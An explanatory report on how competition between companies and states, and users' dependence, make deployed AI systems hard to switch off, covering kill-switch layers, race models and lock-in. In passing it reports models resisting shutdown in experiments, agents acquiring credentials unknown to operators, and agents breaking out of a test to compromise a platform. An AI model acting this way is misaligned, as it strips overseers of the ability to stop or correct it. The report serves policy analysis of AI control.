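# How competition between states and companies makes deployed AI hard to switch off

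## What it means to switch off a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a model that customers, staff or armed forces are using, rather than one still in training or testing. Switching it off means stopping it, temporarily or permanently, for some or all of its users. Its operators usually have the technical means to do this, but they may hesitate because a company or state that stops can fall behind a rival that continues, and because customers, armies and investors come to depend on a system once it works.

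In June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off two of the most capable AI models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide only on 1 July. Switching the models off was easy and took a matter of hours, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but denied that a narrow flaw in its safeguards justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". When the controls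 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the interval ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Five acts under one name

People use "halt" for any deliberate stop, and a good deal of confusion comes from not saying what stops.

A developer or the owner of the computers can halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and a government could do so indirectly by capping the computing power that anyone may use for training. Halting a run doesn't interrupt any customer's service, though the developer may fall behind its competitors. It also leaves every system already in use running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore separate limits on training from limits on inference, which is the running of a trained model, because rules about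 training come too late for a dangerous system that already exists. Similarly, Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the proposals to slow AI development that company heads endorsed in September 2026 concern the pace of new capabilities and leave open how anyone would stop a system in operation.

A developer can also finish a model and withhold it, or release it to only a few users. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements rather than a statute. This kind of halt is easier on customers than a recall because nobody has to give up a tool they already use.

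Anthropic withdrew a model from all users. A developer can do this with one decision if it controls every place where the model runs, and a government can order it to.

Ending one customer's use of a model is a smaller step, which either the provider or the customer can take. Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' articles, quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a customer's access if the law forbids the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive. The company accepts no liability for what the customer loses. The Pentagon, as a customer, removed Anthropic earlier in 2026, while the model kept running for everyone else. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth was still celebrating the decision in June, according to Rozenshtein.

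The last act is stopping copies that other people run. The developer may be unable to stop these copies itself. That power lies with whoever operates the hardware, or with an authority that can compel them to shut the copies down.

### Where the switch sits

A kill switch here is any prepared means of stopping a system quickly. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, and an owner need not be the system's developer. A stop at any level can be precise or blunt, and blunter stops shut down more unrelated activity.

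The narrowest practical place to switch off an AI system is the account. A service provider, or an administrator at the customer's own firm, revokes the passwords and digital keys that an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) uses to do its work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one such product, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The damage is limited to that customer but can be severe. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice whose agent takes on new clients, entering their billing details, running compliance checks and sending out terms. The practice might cope without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. But an operator can revoke only the keys it knows about,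 and Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note signs that agents under test have already acquired credentials unknown to their operators.

At the model layer, the developer can shut off access. If it withdraws the model, harmless users lose it along with dangerous ones. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) judged that the June order ended up hurting cyber defenders. The developer can instead block one kind of request. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the bypass that had alarmed the government. It also flags more innocent coding requests.

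Neither stop works on a user who can switch models. An agent is a model plus a "harness", the software that supplies its memory and connects it to the world. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that a harness cut off from one company's model can use another's. This weakens the stop and, if the user is an ordinary customer, sends their business to a competitor.

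Network operators can isolate a system without stopping it, either by blocking a single internet address or by cutting the connections among many. This layer has many owners, including the data centre's operator, the carriers that move its traffic, and the exchanges where networks meet. Colgan and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to disconnect a facility against its operator's will has to reach all of them, because a single missed path would leave it connected. Other users of the same connections also lose service. Nguyen thinks that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee that a system stops, since a harness is a few dozen lines of code and can run anywhere.

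Chip-level switches are mostly proposals. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* includes one from Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, in which each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Whoever sent the message would control the switch, even if someone else had bought the chip. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware controls of this sort their lowest readiness grade, which they reserve for techniques that lack even working prototypes. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed an "operating license" for chips in 2024, is more hopeful. Axios reports its view that versions of the technology exist but need to be made harder to circumvent. A switch in the chip would also have drawbacks before anyone used it. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected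 that it would make American chips more expensive and less competitive, and leave buyers at home and abroad worried that the US government could shut down their computing.

The operator can cut the power or the network cable at the data centre, which Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls "technically trivial" in Hall's article. But this stops everything in the building, so the company faces liability and angry customers who had nothing to do with the incident, Vermeer says in the Arizona Daily Star piece. A utility may be unable to shut down a data centre from outside. In two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

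The most precise ways to stop an AI system require the most knowledge. To close one account, somebody has to know which account is at fault and who can close it, while cutting power to a building requires knowing only which building. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will end the incident, and to know in advance who owns it and how to contact them. An operator short of time or information can use only the more disruptive mechanisms, which it has the most reason to put off using.

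### Served models and open-weight models

How much any of these switches can do depends on who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. When a company serves a model from machines it controls, users send requests and receive answers, but the weights never leave the company's servers, as Rozenshtein notes. The company can end the service everywhere with one decision. According to Mondaq, hosting the model in the customer's own country does not change this, because the company can still connect to the data centre and shut the service down.

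An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Every download can become a separate system with its own operator. The developer can close its own service or decline to publish the next version, but neither step stops copies already running elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider it very challenging to prevent the use of a powerful model once its weights are public. They are unsure whether it is technically feasible to shut down an AI system that has spread widely across personal computers. Colgan and colleagues observe that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. This also makes a shutdown harder for authorities to enforce.

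Licensed copies fall in between. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses the unpublished weights of a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computing capacity. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The developer is hardly better able to switch the agent off than the publisher of an open-weight model would be, although it does know which firm to contact.

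### Unable, resisted, unaffordable

A harmful AI system may stay on because nobody can stop it, for example when copies are scattered across private machines. It may also resist being switched off, as models have done in controlled experiments. Perez treats this resistance as a separate problem for engineers and lawyers. Or the people who could stop the system may judge that they would lose too much by doing so. This report is about that judgement and how competition shapes it.

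Vermeer thinks operators would often be unwilling to use a kill switch. "The incentives are just not aligned" to use one, he told Hall, even when it is easy to build, because a shutdown would weaken the operator's competitive position and disrupt operations. He adds in the Arizona Daily Star article that it may never be rational for the people responsible for the switch to use it if they are not liable for the harm that results from not using it. Colgan and colleagues also distinguish developers that are unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, from those that are unable to.

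It is harder to establish how often operators keep a system running because of what they would lose by stopping it. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents. A missing switch therefore explains only some of these cases, but the figures do not measure whether operators were willing to stop. An operator with clear authority and a working switch can still prefer to keep the system running, and public accounts of an incident will seldom reveal that reasoning.

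The line between a shutdown that is impossible and one that would cause too great a loss also moves, because what operators choose to build partly determines how large the loss will be. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so an order about some users led to the loss of all of them. If the company had been able to sort its customers, it could have obeyed the order with smaller losses.

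Developers can also decide beforehand whether staff must justify pausing an agent or letting it run. OpenAI revised its procedures after its agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the new rule, Axios reports, staff who receive an alert about an agent must pause it unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing one agent causes little disruption, however, and Perez found no frontier developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

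### Races and two games

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor, whether a company or a government, to accept more risk because others may gain if it holds back. When the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, crudely expressed the worry that American systems would overtake Britain whatever it switched off.

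In a unilateral halt, one competitor stops while its rivals carry on. The danger may then remain while customers move to those rivals. Anthropic tested other models on the software flaws at issue in June and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese rival, could also identify them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it illustrates how the danger can remain after one company stops. In a coordinated halt, rivals stop together, each on condition that the others do too. This usually needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others have kept their promise.

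Whether rivals could agree to switch off their AI systems depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two standard models for this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped than if both carried on. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, though both would be better off if both kept silent. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other will, and to carry on if the other will not. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each hunts the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same.

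In a stag hunt, each rival would stop if it were sure the other would too, so good verification might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would carry on even if it knew the other had stopped, so something must also make carrying on less attractive, such as a penalty. The two sides may also have different incentives. A government that mainly fears loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot correct, may be willing to stop as soon as its rival does. If the rival cares more about winning, it will welcome that halt and keep going.

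## The argument that no competitor can afford to stop first

The argument that no operator of an AI system can afford to switch it off first runs roughly as follows:

1. Running the system gives its operator an advantage over anyone who does without one.
2. At least one rival will keep running its own system, whatever this operator does.
3. The danger falls on everyone, while the advantage goes to the operator alone.
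4. So each operator carries on, past the point at which all of them would prefer that all stopped.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the conclusion follows. Suppose two operators each earn 3 a year from running a system, and each system adds a 2% yearly chance of a disaster in which each operator would lose 100. Each operator then has an expected loss of 2 a year if one system is running and about 4 if both are. After subtracting that loss from income, each operator gets −1 if both carry on and 0 if both stop. But an operator that stops alone gets −2, because it loses its income and still bears the risk from its rival's system, while the rival gets +1. Each operator gets 1 more by carrying on than by stopping, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both stopped, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Premise 2 needs no separate defence here, since the rival has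 the same payoffs.

The two operators would sign a contract to stop if a court could enforce it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on coordination failures, therefore lists difficulty of enforcement as a separate condition for such failures. Its main evidence that AI meets the conditions is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons. But countries already at war have the least reason to hold back, so the case is weak evidence about companies or states at peace.

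### Where the critics disagree

Some critics doubt that the prize is as large as premise 1 requires. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, is unlikely to end the great powers' ability to destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so a state that stopped would have less to fear than the argument implies. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. They could therefore keep racing for a prize that doesn't exist.

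*The Manhattan Trap* also disputes premise 1, but it grants that the prize is enormous and argues that racing for it would be a bad bet even for the likely winner. If superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, did promise decisive military superiority, rivals might go to war to stop the leader from getting it. The leader, in its hurry, might also lose control of what it had built.

Premise 2 can fail if the game is a stag hunt. On premise 3, Sarah Kreps disputes that a faster race is more dangerous. She thinks the worst risks come from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a quick, open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. On enforcement, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control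 can work for AI, but they think leading states and firms could form a "cartel" to police common standards, because members would benefit.

### A race that trades safety for speed

The standard formal model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down.

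After that, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters relative to recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which makes up for the widest possible gap in skill when μ = 1 and half of that gap when μ = 2.

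Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and μ and e are both 1. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by seε/μ. But the half of the time it would have won anyway, its win is now ε more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. At complete safety (s = 1), the gain is ε, twice the loss, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

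The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/2e, which is 0.5 with these numbers. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both stayed completely safe. Neither team can improve its payoff by acting alone. If one returned to complete safety while its rival stayed at 0.5, it would win only one race in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

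Armstrong and colleagues repeat the analysis for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When two teams each know only their own capability x, they choose a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), capped at 1, so a weaker team takes more risk. When both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and its safety level depends on the size of its lead. If it leads by 0.2 and enmity e is 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to go below 0.2, and an AI that works less than a fifth of the time is worth less than 0.2 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, so the weaker team gives up. With a smaller lead, the leader has to take more risk to keep its rival from trying to overtake it.

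Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every version of the model. Adding teams nearly always makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble in that setting and a weak team rarely beats four others.

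The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Complete ignorance is always safest, but whether it is safer for teams to know about each other or only about themselves depends on the case. With two teams, full knowledge is more dangerous than self-knowledge alone at e = 1 and μ = 2, but less dangerous at e = 0.5 and μ = 1.

The model shows that teams can reach a very dangerous level of risk through small, sensible steps, even when they all understand the danger and none of them wants a disaster. Its percentages don't estimate real risk, because nobody has measured enmity or μ for actual AI companies.

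### Leaders, laggards and what they know

In real races the better competitor sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a quantity called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Under its formula, a state that leads by 0.2 after deducting its precautions wins about 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 88% at a decisiveness of 10. Races with higher decisiveness are usually more dangerous.

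States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are level cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. This gives some support to Kreps's hope for openness when a small lead decides little, but much less when the winner takes everything. Ignorance can also start a race that knowledge would have prevented. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

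Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side relies partly on the other to take precautions. Their model fits deployed AI better than the 2013 model does, since a company that comes second keeps running its AI systems.

Whether the leader or the laggard takes more risk depends on how far apart they are and how much they fear losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states over many rounds. In each round, a state can deploy a technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version available to it or, once it knows enough, a weaker version that it can run more safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the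 loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

A moderately hostile laggard waits until it catches up, as does one too far behind to win even by skimping on safety. The dangerous laggard is hostile and fairly capable. It has a real chance of winning with its current capability, but only if it deploys before it knows how to do so safely. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at lower risk, so a close race may be safer than one with a desperate laggard. The leader's behaviour depends partly on what it expects from the laggard. It may deploy early and accept more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, but it may hold off if it expects both sides to be careful once they are level.

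Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can when each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both can hold off until they know more. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. A dependable kill switch might have the same effect if operators who trusted it deployed systems they would otherwise have held back. These figures describe the safest outcomes the model allows, and rivals who fail to settle on those outcomes would do worse.

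### Stopping a system that already runs

These models concern the decision to launch. A team that waits gives up a chance at a future prize, but an operator that switches off a running system gives up income or military capability it already has. A company can see the lost income in its accounts, and its customers will complain within hours. The loss also grows as customers come to rely on the system. If the shutdown prevents a disaster, the operator has no visible result to justify the decision.

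In the invented example above, each operator knew that it earned 3 a year, but in practice the 2% chance of disaster would be a guess. If the true figure is 4%, an operator should stop even if its rival carries on, because it gives up 3 to avoid an expected loss of 4. If it is 1%, two running systems give each operator an expected loss of only 2, less than the 3 it earns, so even a joint halt isn't worthwhile. People who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they differ by a few percentage points on a risk that nobody can measure well.

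The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects such disagreement to last. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world in which AI gradually takes over decisions from people while many of them get richer, and informed observers still argue over whether anything has gone wrong. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that it has. Christiano adds that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

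Stopping a running system is easier than this argument suggests, for two reasons. First, a deployed system produces evidence that a planned one cannot, and a bad enough incident might settle whether to stop it, although months without trouble will encourage operators to keep it running. Second, a stop can be short, as Fable 5's was. An operator that restarts quickly may recover most of its customers, while a developer that gives up a model before building it cannot recover this way.

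### When no single switch would end the process

When there are two rivals, each knows whose system would have to stop, but a large economy that runs on AI may have no single system to stop. Christiano supposes that some states "put on the brakes" while the rest of the world continues, and that those states quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives a general account of why this might happen. "Multipolar" here means that many powerful actors are using AI, with none in charge. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step, and it recovers if someone drops out. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Shutting down one AI system or one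 company may likewise leave the process intact, because a competitor takes over the work.

His main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose ground. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Some people eventually ask their governments to shut down the automated companies. By then, a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so it doesn't happen.

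Critch changes the details between versions (engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed) but keeps the ending, to show that competitive pressure drives the outcome. But the companies in the story also pursue opaque objectives left over from training, which don't match what people want. Some of the harm therefore comes from faulty AI, and it is hard to say how much competition alone would cause. The story is a scenario, not a forecast. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter that includes the story, treat race dynamics as making other risks worse rather than as a separate source of catastrophe.

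On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gives two reasons why people could not reverse such a change once they had delegated most work to AI. The first is that the AI systems could stop them. The second is that people would have no other way to get the work done, and nearly everyone active in the economy, among whom he counts the AI systems, would oppose going back.

Critch thinks the problem is tractable. He notes that persuading a whole group to skip the restaurant can be easier than persuading one member to leave it. If AI competition works the same way, getting many operators to halt at once could be easier than getting one to halt alone, even though more people must agree.

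### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI, including "competitive dynamics", defined as a race among developers or states that makes the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely. Following the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts scored the severity only of risks they said they knew about, by spreading 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

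Experts rated the expected severity of competitive dynamics over the next five years at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the highest of the risks listed. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics was 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments went on as they were, and 7% if they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. This was one of the largest drops for any risk.

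Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into that drop. It might mean that experts think races are fairly easy to restrain, but a risk that starts high also has further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have pictured a different set. The 16.6% is also probably on the high side, because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

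The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to governments and to the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues see a difficulty in this because, as in premise 3, a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large. The survey did not cover how much harder slowing down would be for a developer whose system was already in use.

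## The argument that dependence keeps systems running

A company with no rivals could still find a running AI system hard to switch off. People who use a system arrange their work around it and give up other ways of doing the same job, so removing it becomes more disruptive over time, an effect economists call lock-in.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), his dilemma is that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

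Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He found it high for projects with long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, and advised societies to prefer technologies made up of many small units. AI data centres resemble these projects, but a developer can withdraw a single model in hours, so most of the lock-in comes from the buildings, the contracts and users' habits.

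The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made cars cleaner. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. People kept driving and burning coal throughout, so these cases show that a society can fix a technology while still using it, which is easier than giving it up. The article adds that regulating late works only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible first. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and general-purpose AI seems to fit that description.

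### What a stop would cost, and who would pay

A developer that switched off its models would notice the lost revenue first. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about $184 million a day, and the company has no other large business to make up for a loss. In one recent quarter, more than 80% of its revenue came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Withdrawing its newest models would therefore put most of its revenue at risk, unless customers accepted older ones.

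If Anthropic withdrew a deployed model and investors took that as a sign of more withdrawals to come, its share price would fall further than the lost sales alone could explain. The valuation it sought before its stock-market debut rested partly on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). But shareholders would not make the decision. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. The founders could accept the loss, although they would still need investors' money later.

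Computing contracts bind the company for longer. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists Broadcom, Google, SpaceX and Amazon as receiving the largest shares. When the known total was $518 billion, Anthropic reportedly had to pay about 80% of it whether or not customers used the capacity.

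A bill that a company must pay whether or not it runs a model affects the decision to stop only by reducing how much the company would save. Suppose a developer earns 10 from a model and spends 8 on computing. Stopping costs it 2 if it can cancel the computing and 10 if it can't. A long stop could also leave it unable to pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so even slower growth could raise the risk of default. If Anthropic defaulted, its suppliers and lenders would share the loss. Google and Amazon would be exposed in more than one way, because they also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models.

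These contracts matter much less for a short stop. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the next year's commitments even without revenue, though it would also have to pay wages and other costs. The company also says that a shortage of computing power, rather than of customers, limits its growth. If so, it could run other models on the computers a withdrawn model had used. The contracts therefore give it a strong reason to keep selling AI but a weaker reason to keep any particular model running.

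Collingridge described how investment in capacity can create the demand that justifies it. In his "hedging circle", energy planners build for a high forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the ample supply, and the forecast comes true. AI companies could create demand in the same way. Anthropic, for example, usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and must then find customers to use it. In 2026, however, demand exceeded supply, and the company had to buy $5 billion of extra short-term capacity.

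A customer that has to replace a model must redo some of the work of building software and procedures around it, such as writing instructions that suit the model, testing its answers and connecting it to the firm's records. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its platform for building software and one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A customer that relies on both has more to replace. The provider or a government can decide to switch off a model, but the customer bears the cost because the provider's standard terms exclude liability. According to Mondaq, a firm in a regulated sector may also face penalties if it made no plan for losing the service, because such a loss was foreseeable after the June withdrawal.

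Lost skills and missing staff are harder to replace than software. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026. Over the preceding year, the company's revenue grew by about 1,200% and its headcount by about 170%. These figures suggest that Anthropic has far too few engineers to do the same work by hand, though they don't show that its engineers have forgotten how to program. If Anthropic had to stop all its models because of a fault, its staff would have to look for the fault without the tool that writes most of their code. Managers' decisions about hiring and training, often made years before a stop, determine how much it would disrupt a firm, but employees and customers bear much of that disruption.

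Someone waiting for a benefit payment or a hospital appointment can't switch to another provider if a public service stops. Officials can choose to keep paper procedures and trained staff, but a foreign company or government may decide when the AI stops. Mondaq notes that the American order in June cut off the United Kingdom without warning. The officials who issued it were not accountable to British users. Armed forces that rely on AI face a similar problem with more at stake.

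Like an outage, the June withdrawal could show how much people depended on the system, but only to a limited extent, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and few customers can have built much on it. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, and the company's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter. By Collingridge's reasoning, Fable 5 was easy to withdraw because users had not had time to adapt to it. Ordinary outages that last a few hours can also understate dependence, because people can put off much of their work until the service returns. Losing an established model for several months would test dependence much more severely.

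### How competition removes the fallback

A firm can limit its dependence by keeping people and procedures that can do the work without AI. Keeping them costs money every year, so a rival without a fallback can charge less until something goes wrong.

Suppose a fallback costs 4 a year and a stop would cost an unprepared firm 40. The fallback pays for itself only if the chance of a stop is above 10% a year. If the chance is 5%, going without a fallback costs an average of 2 a year, so a firm that considers only its own accounts will drop it. A firm that keeps its fallback may lose its customers before a stop happens.

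Dependence also makes a stop less likely. Each firm that drops its fallback adds to the damage that a stop would do, so officials and developers become more reluctant to order one. If the chance of a stop then falls from 5% to 2%, the fallback saves an average of only 0.8 a year and still costs 4. Firms that had kept their fallbacks now have less reason to keep them. Each firm may be judging its own risk correctly, but together they make it very damaging to stop a system that turns out to be dangerous.

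A regulator can weaken this pressure by requiring every firm in a sector to keep a fallback, so that no firm gains an advantage by dropping its own. Mondaq cites existing rules that require operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to prepare for foreseeable disruption. Such rules don't bind competitors abroad, who can still undercut the firms that comply.

Competition can keep alternatives from being developed, as well as remove fallbacks. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's view that rival firms or states may put all their effort into improving one technology and stop exploring others. A society that later wants to give up that technology may have no replacement.

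### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest version of the argument. People have influence over economies, cultures and states partly because all three depend on human work and cooperation. Companies need workers, and governments need people who earn wages and pay taxes. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions can function with less help from people, and people lose some of their power to demand changes.

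These losses can reinforce one another. People without wages depend more on the state for income, while a state that no longer needs their labour has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system seizing power. If so, people who wanted to switch the systems off would depend on those systems for their income and have little power to force a shutdown.

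Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, disputes this in his rough notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that even if AI did all the work, people would still own the capital and hold the offices of state. He expects a small group of people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want. The leaders of a few states and companies would have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. These leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single prisoner's dilemma. And because the problem would develop slowly, people could respond as it emerged, knowing much more than they do now.

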